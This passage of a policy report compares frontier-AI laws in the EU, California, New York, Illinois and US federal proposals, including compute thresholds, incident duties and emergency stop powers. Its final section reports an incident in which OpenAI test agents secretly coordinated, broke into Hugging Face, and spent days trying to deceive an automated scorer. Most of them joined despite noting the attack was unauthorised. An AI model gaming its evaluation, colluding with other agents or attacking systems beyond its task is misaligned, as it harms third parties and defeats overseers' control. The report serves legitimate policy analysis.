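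It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases to the public. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that it may. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. But the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion matters most for loss of control, because a company could lose control of an experimental model it never intended to sell.

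### How many models pass the threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, slightly below Epoch's count of 33 that June. Their median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028, and 90 per cent of the outcomes in their forecasting model fell between 103 and 306.

They first estimated how quickly the compute used for AI would grow. Past training data suggested 6.3 times a year, while an analysis of chip production and spending suggested 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight:

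(6.3 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They then assumed that developers would spend 40 per cent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models at least a tenth the size of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of the training compute in the data.

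Kumar and Manning call their weighting of the two growth rates subjective. Their data covered only models that met Epoch's tests of importance, such as high cost or many users, so the forecast may miss some models. It could also overestimate the Commission's workload, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe. Fewer companies than models will be involved, because one developer can have several such models.

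Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering each new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was only 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028. This approach resembles Hooker's proposal to examine the top few per cent of models, but it would not require every model to be tested and ranked. It is also closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. But a new model as dangerous as last year's leaders could fall below the threshold because someone had since trained a much larger one. Smaller developers would also need reliable figures for the largest run, which its developer might want to keep secret.

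### Pressure to raise the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and other experts also supported revising the threshold, though not necessarily for the same reasons or to the same figure. They also supported a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

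The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without reopening all of it. Article 51 requires such changes "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, published six studies that could inform a decision. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists their subjects, including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, changes in a model's behaviour and the use of reach as a criterion.

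By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. If these are the criteria in Annex XIII, the Commission put off work on the part of the law that would be most useful against dangerous small models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold in April, although tens of models were expected to pass the existing one within months.

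The Commission appears to have left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP through most of 2026. In mid-November, the compliance company Holistic AI's page *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* still described Article 51 as unchanged since its adoption.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would cut the number of models in Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 from 165 to 81. Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, although anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The higher threshold would also still miss dangerous models below 10^25. The best argument for raising it is that officials could give more time to the most capable models and to finding smaller ones to designate.

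South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties based on cumulative training compute. Its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same figure that California and New York use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with almost no revenue up to €15 million.

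The Commission first used these powers in August, when it asked developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. About 20 companies received questions on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

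OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen said that the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that terrorists might later obtain highly capable models or use them to develop biological weapons. The Commission's early attention to the largest developers therefore fits the incidents it knew about, but it also reflects a shortage of staff.

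Soares reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all the new posts went to those two teams, 110 people would have to deal with the 165 models in the median forecast for 2028, as well as the many general-purpose models below the threshold.

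Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She also said it should not neglect biological risks and loss of control just because no visible disaster had occurred. Her advice makes sense for a small office, but following it would leave staff little time to look for dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission is not automatically notified of those models, so it depends on its own staff or the scientific panel to notice them.

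## California, New York and Illinois: laws for large developers

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047. The law makes developers publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, an approach that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended to Newsom as "trust but verify". Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of dangerous models. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on SB 53.

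### A large model and a large company

The unofficial full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and has a few light duties. Heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

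The revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a company cannot avoid being classed as large by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product could pay for many training runs of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million each, and still not count as large. New York's law, as first passed, instead set a threshold of more than $100 million spent on compute, which such a start-up could meet without any revenue.

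Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more companies. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The law's preamble states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that California may then need more legislation. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 left out such models, but he signed SB 53 with the same gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

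### The states' definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also contribute by one of three routes:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
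- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion is not one of the routes SB 53 lists. If a model convinced millions of voters of a false story, the effect on the election would not count, however large. A company that offers a sufficiently large model in both Europe and California must therefore address harmful manipulation under the EU's rules but not under SB 53. Some persuasion could still fall under the second route, which covers theft by deception. For example, an unsupervised agent that tricked a bank into transferring $2 billion would meet the definition.

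The same route leaves out much misuse. If a hacker directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, a person is supervising the model, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition. SB 1047 had no such condition for attacks on critical infrastructure. Ordinary fraud is excluded both because it consists of many separate incidents and because people supervise the model. A gang that used a model to take $10,000 from each of 150,000 families would steal $1.5 billion and still fall outside the definition.

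The definition also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Earlier models are therefore not part of the baseline for marginal risk, so a developer cannot excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives the same advice.

### Duties and penalties under SB 53

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a danger. Only the protection for staff extends to dangers from the company's smaller models.

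A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, limits the risks and protects unreleased weights from theft;
- review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
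- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The duty to assess internal use applies even to models that a company never releases, which the AI Act may not cover.

Under the California law, only the state attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only from a large frontier developer. A smaller developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and hid an incident would break the law but not face this penalty. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the EU could fine it up to 3 per cent. The California law probably relies more on publicity and employees than on fines.

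Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies also write the frameworks themselves, so they can make vague promises that are easier to keep.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

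New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some smaller models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

New York has since removed that clause. Hochul thought the act lacked "adequate specificity", so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article with definitions that closely follow California's and do not mention distillation. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model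 only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

The original clause would have covered some distilled models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the smallest ones. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 2.7 × 10^24, which would have cost about $1.9 million, so the clause would not have covered a distilled model of that size. The amendment mainly exempted distilled models that used between about 7 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations.

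Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three states now use the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. They differ in how they check on developers:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with most duties from January 2028 |
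| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

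New York will create an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large frontier developers will fund the office. They may not develop or offer a frontier model in the state without filing the ownership statement. The law exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

The audits in Illinois partly address the complaint about verification. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that outside auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. The developer will publish a redacted summary, and state officials will receive the full report. Auditors can therefore reveal when a developer has broken its commitments, but it is less certain whether they could fail a developer for committing to too little.

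Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets these laws as applying to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the state's House passed it unanimously, the company published a framework designed to fit all three laws. Connecticut has chosen a narrower law, which Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes as focused on internal risk reporting and employee protection.

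### Regulating developers instead of models

The revenue test reflects a wider debate about who should bear these duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office, and later went to OpenAI, which such laws would cover.

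Several of the dangers in SB 53 depend on how a company behaves. Weak security can let a thief steal a model's weights, and an agent may evade control inside a laboratory months before the company has a product to sell. Rules for companies can cover both dangers, and they can also work better when techniques change. For example, a developer could train five models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, make them work as a team and let them reason at length. None of the five would pass 10^26 operations, but together they might be as capable as a model that did. A law that covered the developer could require it to assess the whole system.

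SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and their safety frameworks need to cover only their frontier models. Meta earns far more than $500 million a year, but it could release another model the size of Llama 3.1 405B without having to assess it under SB 53. The revenue test therefore narrows the compute test without covering any of the models that the compute test misses.

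The main weakness of regulating only large developers is that it misses dangerous models from small companies. A lower size threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover more companies whose models are harmless.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because the people who run and modify them may have no connection with the developer. A large developer would have to summarise its risk assessments before releasing a frontier model's weights. But someone who later removed the safeguards would not become a frontier developer under the three laws' shared definition unless they had also used more than 10^26 operations, a far higher threshold than the EU's one-third rule. "No one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models," the law professor Ellen Goodman said at a panel discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators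 Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

Howell (2026) objects on different grounds in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would keep frontier-model laws separate from rules on discrimination and surveillance, which would apply to how people use a system, whatever its size. The two views are compatible, but neither fully addresses a small general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon, since no industry regulator is responsible for a criminal working at home.

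### How many models and companies the laws cover

When President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had passed it. Maldonado identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to pass it, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Epoch AI has estimated that its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of training compute can be very inaccurate, but Grok 4 would still exceed the threshold even if this one were four times too high. By July 2026, Mondaq counted "only a handful" of models above the threshold.

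There is no official count of the companies these laws cover, but National Law Review estimates that the Illinois law covers only a handful of the largest developers. Officials should get a firmer number from 2027 through the ownership statements in New York and Illinois.

Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 by the end of 2028. The number of companies with heavier duties should grow more slowly, partly because some developers will have too little revenue to qualify for them.

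Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations, or restructure to avoid the $500 million revenue threshold. The second seems unlikely, because a company would have to give up sales or separate itself from its affiliates to avoid duties that leading developers already largely perform. Stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be a smaller sacrifice, and a developer that was not competing for the lead might do it.

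### The first year and the review of the definitions

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, notes that some previously hypothetical risks had been documented in the year since the law passed. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer also worked on the California report that inspired the law, so the study is not an independent assessment. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and leaves open which companies such laws should cover.

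The law may miss some of that evidence. An intrusion into another company's database that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is not by itself a critical safety incident. It becomes one if the model also deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers can choose whether to report incidents with models below the threshold, so the state could learn little about whether smaller models are becoming dangerous.

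*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to let companies revise their safety methods, but it does not justify leaving the law's scope fixed at 10^26 operations and $500 million, because those thresholds are also detailed rules.

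By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power. New York's new office may also recommend changes in its yearly reports, which start in 2028.

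Maldonado wants a definition that is based on capabilities relevant to the risks and updated regularly. California's instructions make that hard because its reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets all three criteria better than a capability test does.

The reviewers must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier, and that of a large developer on companies with ample resources. Following these instructions will probably mean raising the compute threshold as training runs grow. The department does not have to look for dangerous models below the threshold, which the preamble leaves to future legislation.

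## Federal action and proposals in the United States in 2026

The laws of California, New York and Illinois use a number that a developer can calculate before training to determine which models they cover. The federal government had no such law in 2026. In June it used export controls against two models from one company, and in September it obtained voluntary promises from six companies. Members of Congress and one AI company also drafted bills that would let the government stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

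### Export controls and voluntary promises

Access to two of Anthropic's models stopped on 12 June 2026. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic attributed this to restrictions under US export controls. Such controls normally limit transfers of goods and technology to foreign countries and people. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

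The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says the administration acted "with little to no justification". More broadly, it objects that the executive can declare a model dangerous without meeting published criteria, explaining its decision or offering an appeal. A company could still sue under the First Amendment, which Cato thinks protects much of the development and use of AI. But the company would struggle to prove that officials were punishing its opinions if they did not have to give reasons.

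Cato also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, warned that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". If so, whether a company faces export controls could depend more on its relations with the government than on how dangerous its model is.

When officials choose models one at a time, they can act against a small model as easily as a large one. But a developer cannot know before training whether officials will choose its model, so it has no specific duties to prepare for. The June restrictions also worked only because Anthropic's models were not open-weight.

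On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is not legally enforceable. Tam describes it as part of the administration's general preference for voluntary safeguards.

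The accord applies only to the six companies that signed it, so it would not cover a small company that released a dangerous model. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the EU code but not the accord.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the three states use. It divides the developers of these models into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

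| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed verifier assess the company's safety measures, with a report at least every six months |

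SB 53 does not count the start-up with $2 billion from investors as large, but the spending test could cover it once it had spent $1 billion on AI and its revenue over three years had passed $50 million. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Congressman Scott Franklin praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies and sparing start-ups.

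The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. But it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of ways a model can contribute. An attack on a power grid could therefore count even if a hacker directed every step, a case SB 53 appears to exclude. The definition still omits persuasion and ordinary fraud.

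Developers would have to report more incidents under the bill than under SB 53. Losing control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

The licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas auditors in Illinois will check whether it has followed its own framework. The bill considers precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage:

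0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

A popular model could easily be worth more than $100 million to its users, so it might pass despite a risk that many people would find unacceptable. Verifiers would also have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order its developer to stop training, releasing or using it. This power would cover frontier developers in all three tiers. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but would normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first. The order would last up to 45 days, and the company could request a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges until the secretary made the order final. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal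 would need a new written finding.

A provisional order could therefore last more than twice as long as the June restrictions before a court could fully review it. But the company would know the basis for the order and what it had to do to get it lifted, which critics say was not the case in June. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this clause would have prevented the June restrictions depends on the government's reason for them. If it had cited espionage, for example, the clause would probably not have applied.

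An emergency order could reach models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the dangerous model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, which could include a distilled model with 30 billion parameters. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so an unconnected person who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

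The bill has no similar way to cover a small model that became dangerous independently. The new under secretary for AI security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though any review of the threshold would have to consider improvements in training efficiency, which are the main reason to lower it.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. But on 15 September, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that they were still debating its main provisions.

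Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test models. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A broad duty could cover a dangerous small model without a compute threshold, but a small developer would have little idea what the law required until officials or courts decided.

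Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft among lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

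| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft, September | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Not publicly settled | Frontier models |
| Harms that count | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes | Major risks, not publicly defined | Similar figures, through a biological weapon, cyberattack or escape from control |
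| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary, with court review later | The government, with the courts' role under discussion | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| State law | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides rules on certain AI risks | Overrides some rules in the same three areas as the House bill |

Anthropic would be subject to the law it is proposing, and it was the company affected in June. According to The News, its draft would prohibit every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model, so it would protect Anthropic from a repeat of that episode. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes the company calling its proposals "sensible policies". Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the draft carefully, but the House bill uses the same figures and also limits other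 agencies.

Other proposals select systems in different ways. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems. This power would conflict with the FRONTIER Act unless Congress rewrote one of them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a ban on "superintelligence" planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They define it by whether a system matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities, so a smaller model could in principle qualify. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

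### Disputes over the bar for intervention

The News notes that reporters considered $1 billion and 50 people a high bar. SB 53 uses similar figures, but mainly to define the risks a company must assess and report. In Anthropic's draft, the figures determine when the government may intervene. A model about to help an attacker cause $900 million of damage and kill 40 people would fall below both figures, and so would most intrusions like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July.

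The requirement that the danger be imminent may matter more than the figures. Evaluators might find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but have no evidence that anyone planned to do so. By the time they had that evidence, it might be too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

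The FRONTIER Act may already allow some earlier action. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the secretary could act if the risk existed now, even if the disaster might be years away. A court could reject this reading because it would make the word "imminent" almost meaningless.

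Industry critics fear that the government and its auditors would have too much power. NetChoice, a trade group, objected that the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier House draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Cato objects to officials having discretion without rules, and a statute with written findings, time limits and court review would address much of that objection. Anthropic's draft goes furthest in limiting discretion, since it requires a judge's approval before a model is stopped. The Senate draft could leave officials with more discretion unless negotiators define what counts as reasonable precautions.

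### Federal pre-emption and the prospects for the bills

All three proposals would pre-empt, or override, some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the FRONTIER Act would pre-empt. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children, so most laws against fraud and faked sexual images would remain in force.

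But the bill could prevent states from covering smaller models. Its pre-emption clause on incident reporting refers to any AI model, although the federal reporting duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations. California might be unable to require incident reports about smaller models even though no federal law required them. The pre-emption clauses on disclosure and audits are less clear, because they refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. SB 53 left smaller models to future legislation, and the bill could block some of that legislation.

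An earlier House draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill failed after the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader to oppose it. He said at a December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets no time limit on pre-emption.

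At the same debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This argument is weaker against the existing frontier laws, which place their heavier duties on large companies. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

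The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

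In November Trahan proposed replacing the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause with a federal minimum, which would let states keep stronger laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

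None of these proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act that month and a floor vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the Senate negotiations.

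President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, saying the government already had adequate powers. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats, with the 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Lau and colleagues report, would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if every member voted.

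## The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence on loss of control

In July 2026, the same month Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. The incident is one of the best-documented cases of AI systems acting outside the control of the people responsible for them. It was less severe than the loss of control that worries lawmakers, because people were able to stop it.

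### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string of characters called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

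*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for others. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

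Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they could have submitted the flags on the first day and received full marks.

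The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

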